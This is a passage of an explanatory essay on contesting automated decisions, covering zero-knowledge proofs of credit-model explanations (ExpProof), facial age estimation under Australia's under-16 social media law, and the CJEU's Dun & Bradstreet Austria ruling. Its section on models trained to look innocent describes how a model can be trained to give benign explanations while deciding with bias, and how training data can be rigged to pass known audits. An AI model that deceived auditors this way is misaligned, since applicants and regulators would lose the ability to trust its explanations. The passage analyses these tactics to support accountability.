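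Here the best lower bound is also 9.875, so the gap is zero. If the lender reported a slope of −2 to play down the role of debt, the objective value would be 130. No valid bound exceeds 9.875, so the gap would be at least 120.125 and the proof would fail. The check must allow a small gap because the software rounds every number, so its answer may differ slightly from the exact one.

Finally, the lender proves that the features in the explanation have the largest coefficients. The applicant learns the decision and the explanation, and the proof reveals nothing more about the weights. The decisions and explanations still reveal something about the model, as they would without a proof.

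### Speed and accuracy in tests

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets that researchers often use to study fairness: Adult, Credit and German Credit. Each describes people by 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than 1,000 weights in total, and the random forests had five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 neighbours and listed five features. The results are averages over 50 people and come from the version of ExpProof that draws neighbours from a bell curve and weights them equally.

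| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

Checking a proof takes little enough computation for an applicant to do it on a phone. Generating one takes the lender longer but is manageable. A lender that explained 10,000 refusals a day with LIME and a small neural network would need about 195 hours of proving time each day, or nine servers like the one in the test, which had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. The test used no special parallelization.

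Yadav and colleagues also measured how well each explanation matched the model. They drew 1,000 new points near each person and counted how often the linear formula and the model agreed. The versions of LIME that need less computation did about as well as the standard one, and BorderLIME did as well or better. Converting the neural networks' weights to four decimal places, which the proof software required, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

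BorderLIME can jump over a place where the decision changes if its steps are too long. Yadav and colleagues chose the step length by trial and error on the 50 test cases and left finding the best value to later work.

### How large a model can now be proved

Since 2025, other researchers have made proofs of inference practical for models far larger than those in the ExpProof tests. An earlier system, zkLLM (2024), handled language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to verify.

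In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve can prove the output of a model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The proof hides the weights and is 18.8 MB. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

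Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg intends them for models whose weights are already public, and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights.

A typical credit-scoring model is tiny by comparison, so size no longer prevents a lender from proving its decisions. Explanations take more computation to prove because LIME runs the model hundreds of times. At zkLLM's speed, the 301 separate proofs needed for one explanation of a 7-billion-parameter model's decision would take more than 32 hours. With Sable, they would take nearly 8 hours and cost about $19 for prompts of 4,096 tokens. A lender using Sable with a secret model could produce only about 66 explanations before it reached the 20,000 proofs at which Solberg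 expects the weights to leak.

FlashProve and Sable both replace a language model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its outputs. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A lender that used the original for decisions and the whole-number version for proofs would be swapping models again, even if it meant no harm. To avoid this, it has to make its decisions with the whole-number version.

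In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) instead tries to prove the original model's work by checking a random sample of the computation, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation or the tokens wrong and still pass. The check may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it is much less useful for a loan decision, where the lender could change the one word that matters. Song says the system does not protect against small-scale tampering with the output.

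### A true explanation of a wrong refusal

Suppose the lender with the misplaced zero adopts ExpProof. The lender takes the applicant's debt from its own record and refuses her as before. The explanation gives debt as the factor that lowered her score, by nearly 10 points per thousand. Her phone checks the proof and accepts it.

The lender did not swap models or tamper with the settings, and debt does lower scores under its formula. But it used a debt figure of 18,000, when she owes 1,800. ExpProof takes the input *x* as given, so the proof is valid even though that figure is wrong.

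Whether she discovers the mistake depends on who supplies *x*. Yadav and colleagues assume that the customer does. If she enters 1,800 herself, the lender cannot produce a valid proof that its model refused her, because the model approves people with that debt. The missing proof would be strong evidence that the lender had used other data. But real lenders also use data from their own databases and credit bureaus. The lender then has to send her its version of *x* before she can verify anything, and she can find the 18,000 by reading it, without the proof.

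A badly designed app could easily lose this benefit. If it fetched *x* from the lender, checked the proof and displayed only a green tick, she would never see the wrong figure. A lender that did not want to disclose its data could also change the protocol so that she received only a commitment to *x*. The proof would still verify, even though the explanation was computed from a debt ten times her real one.

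The explanation might also mislead her about what to do. It suggests that she should reduce her debt, which is advice for recourse. If she paid off the whole 1,800 and the lender's record still showed 18,000, the lender would refuse her again.

### What LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors can establish

The misplaced zero is an error in the data. An applicant might also use an explanation to argue that the model itself is wrong, for example because it rewards something it should penalise. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such an argument usually establishes less than it appears to.

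ExpProof gives an example from the German Credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. LIME's explanation also indicated that asking for more improved her chances. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so something is wrong with the model, though this doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

In a simplified example, each applicant has one feature, a number between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

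A model refuses an applicant at 0.20, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved her at 0.26. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. She is right, so the model must have made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26, and her refusal was correct. The proof of the general result uses the same reasoning. If two cases deserve the same decision and get different ones, at least one decision is wrong, and the explanation does not show which.

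The argument for LIME supposes that a higher value of some feature makes repayment more likely, but LIME reports that it lowers the model's estimate. If the model were accurate for everyone nearby, its estimates would rise with the feature, and a falling line would fit them no better than a flat one. So if LIME's falling line fits well enough, the model's estimates must be inaccurate somewhere nearby. Its decisions could still be right. In the simplified world, the model's estimate falls as the feature rises at 0.60, and at 0.55 it puts the chance of repayment at 0.90, but the model correctly approves loans for everyone between 0.50 and 0.70.

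Anchors, a third method, finds a condition, called an anchor, under which the model almost always gives the same decision to people near the applicant. Suppose the model almost always refuses people with long loans, and the applicant knows a correct rule that people with large savings should get a loan. If more people nearby have both long loans and large savings than the anchor allows as exceptions, the model must be refusing some of them wrongly. The applicant may not be one of them. If the correct rule covered her, it would be enough to prove her refusal wrong without the anchor.

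All three results assume that the applicant's intuition is correct, which it may not be. For example, a very high income can go with irregular self-employment, although people often expect a higher income always to help. If her intuition is wrong, she can't learn anything about the model from a conflict between that intuition and the explanation.

An error on similar applications can still help an applicant contest a decision. If the model refuses small loans and approves slightly larger ones, she might meet Huang and Grote's lower standard, a serious possibility of error, which would be enough for a review. Freiesleben and colleagues are more doubtful because most models make errors somewhere. ExpProof would at least stop the lender from hiding the model's odd behavior behind a false explanation. She would need evidence about her own case to get the decision reversed.

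### Models trained to look innocent

ExpProof guarantees that an explanation matches the committed model, but the lender may have built that model to deceive. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender can train a model to make biased decisions and give harmless-looking explanations. The lender does this by penalising suspicious-looking explanations during training. The lender can then commit to this model, run LIME correctly and produce a valid proof.

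The trick that Slack and co-authors used could also work under ExpProof. ExpProof would stop a lender from committing to one model and running another on the artificial neighbours. But the lender could commit to a single network trained to treat real people and artificial neighbours differently. The network's public structure would not necessarily reveal this, because the difference could lie entirely in the secret weights.

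Yadav and colleagues reply that a zero-knowledge proof of training could prevent this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two kinds. One shows that the developer carried out every training step as declared, on committed data. An auditor who knows the declared procedure can then rule out a hidden term that rewards innocent-looking explanations. The other shows only that the finished model performs as well as claimed on inputs an auditor chooses. A model trained with a hidden term might pass that test, because it can predict repayment well and still give misleading explanations.

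Proofs of training have also become faster and now cover more kinds of model. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a proof of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and is often used for data in tables, such as credit records. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters on a test of 512 tokens, not counting the time to commit to the weights.

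But even if a lender proves perfectly that it followed its training procedure, it can still choose the training data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) left the training procedure unchanged but designed the data so that the model would do well on an audit whose test cases they knew in advance. One model scored over 99% accuracy in the audit and less than 30% on new cases of the same kind. They attacked audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy, not explanations, but a lender that knew how its explanations would be audited could try something similar.

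Another approach is to prove that the model is fair, which would be more useful than a LIME explanation to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Some systems certify group fairness, where a model treats groups such as men and women comparably, and others certify individual fairness, where it treats similar people alike. An applicant can learn little about their own refusal from a group certificate, but more from a certificate of individual fairness, particularly if the lender has to produce one for each applicant.

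These certificates can be vulnerable to the same attack. Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography works, but it only certifies how the model behaves on the audit data, and a lender that has seen those data can prepare its model for them. They propose using test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, an auditor would have to draw the test cases after making the lender commit to its model. The auditor would also need new cases for the next audit, because the lender might know the old ones by then.

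## Online age checks that delete the evidence they used

Sealed logs and ExpProof both depend on the decision record still existing when someone objects. After an online age check, that record may be gone because privacy law can require the company to destroy it. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. They must also destroy the personal information they collect for this purpose once they have used it. A 16-year-old whose age the software estimates as 15 may therefore object after the platform has destroyed the picture used to make the decision.

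Age assurance means any method of working out how old a user is. Age verification uses a known date of birth, for example from a passport. Age inference uses other facts, such as how long an account has existed. Age estimation predicts age from the body, usually the face, and is least reliable for people close to the age limit.

### How software estimates age from a face

The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on other people's faces analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure. The platform typically receives a yes or no, and the provider deletes the picture.

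People of the same age look different, so the software's age estimates vary. Their accuracy is usually measured by the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age. If the software estimates three 16-year-olds to be 14, 17 and 19, the gaps are 2, 1 and 3 years, and the mean absolute error is 2 years. With a minimum age of 16, the software wrongly refuses the person it estimates to be 14 but correctly admits the one it estimates to be 19, even though that error is larger.

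Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports early results from NIST, the US standards institute. The mean absolute error ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years in NIST's child safety test, which focuses on ages 13 to 16. The Australian government later funded a larger trial, which a British certification company ran with school pupils and mystery shoppers. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports that the best systems had errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years. The table gives the combined results of six providers at an age limit of 16.

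| True age | Tests | Accepted as 16 or over | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| 15 | 374 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 16 | 770 | 86.1% | 13.9% |
| 17 | 901 | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 1,174 | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | 98.6% | 1.4% |

The company left out two other providers because they consistently performed badly at this limit, so the table overstates how well the products performed as a group. The company's written commentary also gives lower refusal rates than the table does. Its rates of 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at 17 are close to the table's figures for 17 and 18.

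The software made mistakes in both directions, but far more often in the child's favour. It estimated that nearly three quarters of the 15-year-olds were 16 or over. Fewer than half would have been placed there if the estimates were spread evenly around the true age, so these systems tend to overestimate the age of 15-year-olds.

Wrong refusals are rarer but still make up a large share of refusals near the age limit. Suppose 1,000 people aged 15 and 1,000 aged 16 take the check, and the software errs at the rates in the table. It refuses 267 of the 15-year-olds and 139 of the 16-year-olds, so about one in three refusals is wrong.

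A platform can reduce wrong acceptances with a buffer, accepting only people whose estimated age is well above the limit. In the trial, wrong acceptances for an age limit of 16 almost disappeared once the estimate reached 19 or 20. But a buffer also stops many people who are 16 or 17. The Age Check Certification Scheme accepts that this makes wrong refusals inevitable and that platforms need other methods to correct them.

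### Groups the software may misjudge more often

The mean absolute error in the trial was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for people with the darkest skin. The Age Check Certification Scheme divided each figure by the average of 2.72 and treated any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as fair, adapting a US rule of thumb for detecting employment discrimination. The ratio for people with the darkest skin was 1.11, so the company reported no significant evidence of systemic disparity.

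The test is lenient, since a group could pass with errors 25% above average. It also mixes overestimates with underestimates, so it can't show whether dark-skinned 16-year-olds are refused more often than others. The company suggests comparing wrong and correct acceptances by skin tone as a next step.

The age assurance trial found no consistent or statistically significant sign of worse results for First Nations users, but its samples were too small to settle the matter. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, with errors in both directions, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* also found bias by gender, skin tone and ethnicity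 in such tools, and traced it to gaps in the data available for training and testing.

### What platforms must destroy

Section 63F of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* requires companies to destroy age-check information after using it for the purposes for which they collected it. A company that keeps the information interferes with the person's privacy, and the person can complain to the privacy regulator. The Act gives them no similar right to have the age result reviewed. Its penalties also encourage platforms to turn people away, because a platform faces up to A$49.5 million for failing to take reasonable steps to keep out children under 16, but does not breach that duty by refusing a 16-year-old.

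Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), says in its *Privacy Guidance on Part 4A (Social Media Minimum Age)* (2025) that companies should destroy selfies, images of documents and biometric templates immediately after the check, including temporary copies. Removing the person's name from this material is not enough. A company may keep a minimal record for a limited time, partly to handle complaints. This record holds the yes-or-no result, the method, the provider, the time and a random reference. It should not include the estimated age or a confidence score once these are no longer required.

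When a user is refused, the surviving record might read "under 16, face estimation", with a provider's name and a time. That would show that the check took place, but not whether the software estimated her age as 15.9 or 11, or whether she took the selfie in a dark room. Nobody could rerun the check on the same picture.

The duty doesn't cover information that the platform already held for other reasons, such as posts and account history. The OAIC gives the example of Tia, a 16-year-old with a month-old account whose profile reads "Year 10 goalie". Software flags her as possibly under 16, and a notice explains why. Tia can read her profile and explain that she is in Year 10 and is 16. She has better evidence than someone whose age was estimated from her face, although inference can involve much more personal information.

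### The case for deletion

A person can change a leaked password but not her face or date of birth. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier had used the photos to review appeals about age, so the appeals process created the risk.

Stored age-check records could also be used for surveillance. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* quotes a preliminary finding of the Australian trial that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how individuals had proved their age. The final report found that a minority of estimation providers kept face images, codes derived from faces, or near-miss scores such as "17.9". The Age Check Certification Scheme warned that such data could allow people to be tracked if it were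 combined with session identifiers.

Adults have to pass online age checks too, so keeping every selfie in case someone appeals would create a collection of millions of faces, nearly all from people who never objected. Too few people would use this evidence to justify such a collection, and the law is right to rule it out. It is harder to justify leaving people who are refused with no evidence for an appeal.

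### What a refused user can do

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, expects platforms to offer a review. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age fact sheet* (2026) includes "accessible review mechanisms for users" among its expectations, but describes the guidance as not prescriptive. The law firm Pinsent Masons likewise advises companies that they must have appropriate ways for people to appeal an age check.

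The OAIC describes how a review could work. Aria, who is 16, takes a selfie, and the provider cannot confirm she is old enough. The app tells her the result is only an estimate and that she can prove her age another way or ask for a review. She uploads a photo of an identity document with everything except her date of birth masked. One human reviewer uses it to confirm she is 16, then destroys the image. A new record replaces the old one, and Aria opens her account.

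Aria wins without anyone examining the first decision. The platform's "review" is effectively a second check by another method. The industry generally handles doubtful estimates this way, and seven providers in the trial could send users on to an identity check.

The success rate of such reviews is unknown. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), platforms told the regulator that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026. The totals come without figures for reviews or reversals, so they cannot be used to calculate an overturn rate.

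eSafety received some complaints that platforms had blocked people aged 16 or over, but did not think the problem was widespread. That is weak evidence that the checks are accurate, because many young people had not yet faced one. In its survey of parents, two thirds of those whose child still had an account said that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. If platforms check more people, wrong refusals will probably rise.

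The Act requires an independent review of the scheme within two years of its start. The reviewers must consider whether the scheme's privacy protections are adequate, but they need not consider wrong refusals unless the minister adds them to the review.

### A credential that states only "over 18"

The European Commission published a blueprint in July 2025 for an age verification app that relies on official proof of age instead of estimating age from faces. The user proves her age once to an issuer, for example with a passport or a national electronic identity. The issuer signs a credential stating only that the holder is over 18 and sends it to her phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone presents the credential and the site checks the issuer's signature. The site does not learn her name or date of birth, and the issuer does not learn which site she visited.

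If a user presented the same credential everywhere, two sites could compare signatures and discover they had the same visitor. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of credentials with different signatures, and the phone uses each credential once. But an issuer that worked with a site could still recognise a signature it had made. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this too, because the phone proves that it holds a valid signature on an "over 18" statement without revealing the signature. The Commission's design uses single-use credentials and also provides for zero-knowledge proofs.

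These credentials have no error range, but an eligible person can still be refused. If the issuer has the wrong date of birth, she can check its record against her birth certificate and ask for a correction. A refusal by the website is harder to investigate. Her credential may have expired, the site may not recognise the issuer, or the software may be faulty. Even if the site logs the failure, the design prevents anyone from linking the entry to her, and the issuer knows nothing about the visit. The site could solve much of this by sending her phone a signed receipt with the reason for the refusal. She could show it to a regulator without the site learning who she is.

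### Whether a fresh check makes the old record unnecessary

Deleting the evidence would matter little if a new check could always correct the mistake. This argument is stronger for age than for most automated decisions, because whether someone is 16 does not depend on the evidence the software used. Aria's date of birth settled the question. The deleted selfie would have added little, since the same model would probably give the same estimate for the same picture.

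But the argument depends on the second check not repeating the first one's mistake. Of the 139 wrongly refused 16-year-olds in the earlier example, only about 19 would remain locked out if a second method also wrongly refused 13.9% of people, but independently of the first. All 139 would remain locked out if it misread the same faces.

eSafety illustrates the problem with Jo, a 15-year-old whom facial estimation puts at 16 or over. Jo's father reports the account, the platform asks for another check, and Jo chooses facial estimation again and passes again. A 16-year-old who looks young could fail twice in the same way. Switching to another company's software may not help her, because several providers in the trial acknowledged that common training sets are Western-centric. eSafety wants a platform that still suspects a user is under 16 to require a more robust second method, such as a check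 based on a bank or an identity document.

Retrying the same method sometimes changes the result. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five, and that children got through by trying repeatedly. Part of the error must therefore vary from one selfie to the next, so a retry could also help someone who was wrongly refused. A cap on attempts is necessary to keep children out, but it also limits that person's chances.

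Someone who fails a facial age check and has no identity documents cannot use a document check as a second attempt. The Act forbids platforms to collect government identification for age checks unless they also offer a reasonable alternative, which protects people who do not want to hand over a passport. But the alternative may be facial estimation, which does not help a 16-year-old who has already failed it. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, First Nations and Torres Strait Islander people, new migrants and younger users are less likely to have official identification. Some of them belong to the groups for whom the software's accuracy is most in doubt. Even if they passed a face estimate, they could not turn it into a reusable credential, because the company considers estimates too uncertain for that purpose.

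A new check can also fail to settle whether an earlier refusal was wrong. Suppose a platform refuses a user in December and she passes a face check in March. She might have turned 16 in between, so the new result doesn't show that the December decision was wrong. Her date of birth would settle the question, unlike a credential that confirms only that she is now 16 or over.

The more serious loss is evidence about patterns of error. The OAIC advises platforms to keep only the updated minimal record after a successful review. If a platform follows this advice and does not count its reversals separately, each corrected mistake disappears from its records. Nobody could later work out how often reviews succeed, or whether one provider's software produces most of the errors.

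Platforms could count reversed results for each age-check method and provider without keeping images of anyone's face. They would update the count before deleting the old result. Regulators could measure bias by testing the software on volunteers, as the Australian trial did, using each platform's actual age threshold.

A platform could also let the user keep the evidence. Her phone would store the selfie, and the provider would send her a signed statement of the estimated age, the model version and a hash of the picture. She could then show an independent expert the exact picture the software had judged, while the company kept no copy that could be stolen. The Act appears to allow this, since it permits disclosure with the person's specific and informed consent. However, children could use the estimates to learn which lighting or make-up makes the software judge them older. A platform could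 reduce that risk by releasing the statement only after the user had run out of attempts.

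## The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling on explanations and trade secrets

A credit agency usually still has the data and the formula behind a score, unlike a platform that has deleted a selfie, but it may refuse to reveal them as trade secrets. The CJEU (2025), the European Union's highest court, ruled on such a refusal on 27 February in case C-203/22. It held that people can demand an explanation of how an agency actually used their data. An agency that claims secrecy must give the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

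### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

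The agency had given her little more than a score and a statement that it had "equivalently aggregated" some sociodemographic data about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency and gave it two weeks to provide the information or properly justify withholding it. That judgment became final, but the agency sent nothing more.

CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the agency comply. The city refused in January 2020 because it thought the agency had already done enough. Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the city's administrative court, considered that the city had no power to reopen that question. The court had to write the enforcement order itself, with a daily penalty for delay. The order had to state exactly what the agency must do, so the court appointed a university professor to work that out.

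The court also suspected that the agency had given CK false information, because the score it sent her indicated very good credit but the phone company had refused her for poor credit. The court reasoned that if people could not check what an agency told them, any agency could give false information without being caught.

The expert wanted the agency to give CK the data it had used, a formula that produced her actual rating, and the number the formula assigned to each fact about her. The agency would also have to identify the values at which each number changed. For example, if CK were 38 and the agency gave 12 points to people aged 35 to 44, it would have to tell her how many points a person of 34 or 45 gets. To show that the formula was genuine, the agency would have to produce at least 100 other people's scores, calculated by the same rule within about six months of hers. If those scores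 raised doubts, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required this much. It asked what counts as meaningful information, whether the person must be able to check that it is true, and what to do when checking would expose trade secrets or other people's data.

### The earlier dispute over a right to explanation

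Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

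Article 15(1) entitles people to the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Point (h) also entitles them to know about automated decision-making covered by Article 22. The organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and expected consequences of that decision-making for the person.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that Article 15 therefore guarantees only a general description of how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people to exercise their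 rights, including the right to contest. The applicant with the misplaced zero would learn from a general description that her lender considers debt, but from an explanation of her own refusal she could learn that it had considered a debt of 18,000.

Credit agencies also argued that they only calculate scores and that the lender makes the decision. The lender often does not know how the agency calculated the score, so applicants could get an explanation from neither. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in whether a third party agrees to a contract. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, welcomed the ruling for closing this gap but noted that it left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove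 it.

### What the agency must explain

After putting CK's case on hold to wait for the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU decided that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result it reached about them. Its main argument was that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. It also compared translations of the GDPR. The required information is described as "useful" in French, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Polish, while the English "meaningful" can also suggest that the information must be intelligible. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

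The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the agency used, and how. The agency must provide this even if its system is complicated. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The Vienna expert, however, had wanted CK to have the formula so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU held that a formula alone is not an explanation, but it did not rule out a court ordering disclosure of the formula alongside an explanation.

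For credit scoring, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation would work very well for the misplaced zero. The lender would tell the applicant that it would have approved her with a debt of 10,000 or less, and because she owes 1,800, she would know at once that it had used a wrong figure.

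The example works so well because its invented formula has only one input. With 20 inputs, the lender could choose a counterfactual that leaves out debt. The expert's list would have prevented this by requiring the agency to give the nearest thresholds for every input. The CJEU did not say which variations an agency must describe.

The applicant can also find the error more directly by asking for a copy of her data, where she can see the 18,000 and then demand a correction. The CJEU pointed out that the right to check one's own data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from point (h).

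The right of access also covers data that an agency generates about a person, such as a credit profile. If Dun & Bradstreet had produced one profile for the phone company and shown CK another, she was entitled to see the phone company's profile and to have the agency explain the difference.

The Court of Justice did not require the agency to show that its explanation was true, although the Vienna court had asked about this. It ruled only on what the agency must explain and how clearly. A cryptographic proof like the kind ExpProof offers could provide some of the missing assurance, but the judgment does not require agencies to produce one.

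### What happens when the agency claims secrecy

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. Someone has to weigh the person's rights against the company's in each case, and a national law cannot decide the outcome in advance.

If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court. That body, not the company, weighs the competing interests and looks for a way to inform the person without harming anyone else's rights. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the need to keep some material secret should not lead to a refusal of all information.

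| Material | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| The person's own data, including her score | The person, as a rule |
| A plain account of how the agency used her data | The person, as a rule |
| Formula and weights, if the agency claims secrecy | The authority or court, which decides whether she may see them |
| Other people's data and scores | The authority or court, which decides whether she may see them |

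After the ruling, an agency can no longer end a dispute by calling its formula a trade secret. However, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, notes that consumers still have no right to get the secret information directly. The CJEU did not say whether a company must send the material as soon as it refuses a request or only after the person complains. The Vienna court had also asked what the person must receive in any event when only a judge sees the rest, but the CJEU gave no list.

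Under the EU's trade secrets directive, a judge hearing a case about a stolen trade secret may limit who sees the confidential documents, but must give access to at least one individual from each side and that side's lawyer. The Vienna court had looked to these rules for guidance, but the CJEU did not extend that guarantee to people who ask for an explanation. As a result, a company accused of stealing a scoring formula has a firmer right to see it in court than a customer harmed by the formula.

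### Whether a neutral reader can find the mistake

Letting only an authority or a judge see secret material (in camera review) has clear advantages. A regulator can see everything, including other people's files, and can hire experts to interpret it. It can compare hundreds of decisions, which no applicant could do without invading strangers' privacy. Keeping the formula from the public also prevents people from learning how to game it.

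The Vienna expert's plan shows what a thorough review could achieve. As an alternative to documenting all 100 comparison cases, the agency could let the court choose at least 25 of them. Suppose that the agency secretly used a different formula for one person in ten. If the court chose 25 cases at random, the chance of including at least one of those people would be

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

If the agency did this to one person in 50, the chance would fall to about 40%. Checking all 100 cases would raise it to about 87%, but CK could not have run this test herself.

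Yet the same review could easily miss the misplaced zero, because nothing in the lender's file shows that the applicant owes 1,800. The regulator would have to ask her or her creditors to find out.

CK's case is similar. The agency reported a good score, and a reviewer who looked only at its records might have seen nothing wrong. The contradiction appeared because CK could compare that score with the phone company's refusal.

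The United Kingdom uses a more elaborate version of in camera review in some national security cases, where the government shows secret evidence to the judge but not to the person it concerns. Since 1997, a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, has been able to see the evidence and argue on that person's behalf. After reading it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the person without permission. The advocate can challenge weak reasoning or ask the judge to order more disclosure, but usually cannot check facts with the person, such as where he was on a particular day.

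In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords considered a control order that restricted the movements and contacts of AF, a terrorism suspect. The judges held that AF had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions, even if the detailed evidence stayed secret. The government then revoked the order instead of disclosing more. In 2011 dozens of special advocates told the government that closed proceedings were inherently unfair. This was their opinion, not a measured success rate, but they had seen the secret evidence and had professional reasons to defend their role.

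A credit case is easier, because the facts the applicant most needs to check are about herself and are not secret from her. The regulator could first have the lender send her every fact about her that it had used, including anything it had inferred. She would mark the errors and supply evidence. The regulator would then run the secret formula again with the corrected data and tell her the result. In the case of the misplaced zero, she would learn that the mistake was the reason she was refused the loan, without seeing the formula.

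The CJEU's judgment is compatible with this procedure but does not require it. The procedure would not help a person who thinks the formula itself is unfair. She would have to rely on the regulator to notice the unfairness, or persuade it to disclose enough for her to argue the point herself.

### What Austrian courts and authorities did next

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. After the CJEU's judgment, the Vienna court still had to write its enforcement order in CK's case, and no later ruling from it appears to have been published. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after CK won the right to information about a €10 contract.

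Other people benefited sooner, because on 11 March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation must concern the individual's own case. Agencies that invoked trade secrets would have to disclose them to the authority, and those that broke their duty to inform people could face fines.

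In August 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, on behalf of a person in a dispute with an energy supplier and the credit agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the authority ordered a full explanation within four weeks (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes another agency that denied making automated decisions. The court rejected this, holding that automatically calculating a score counts as an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

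Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), made the right harder to use. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. He asked the credit agency for information in 2021, and both the data protection authority and a lower court sided with him. The lower court found that a poor score could lead a shop to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, but it did not establish that this had happened to him.

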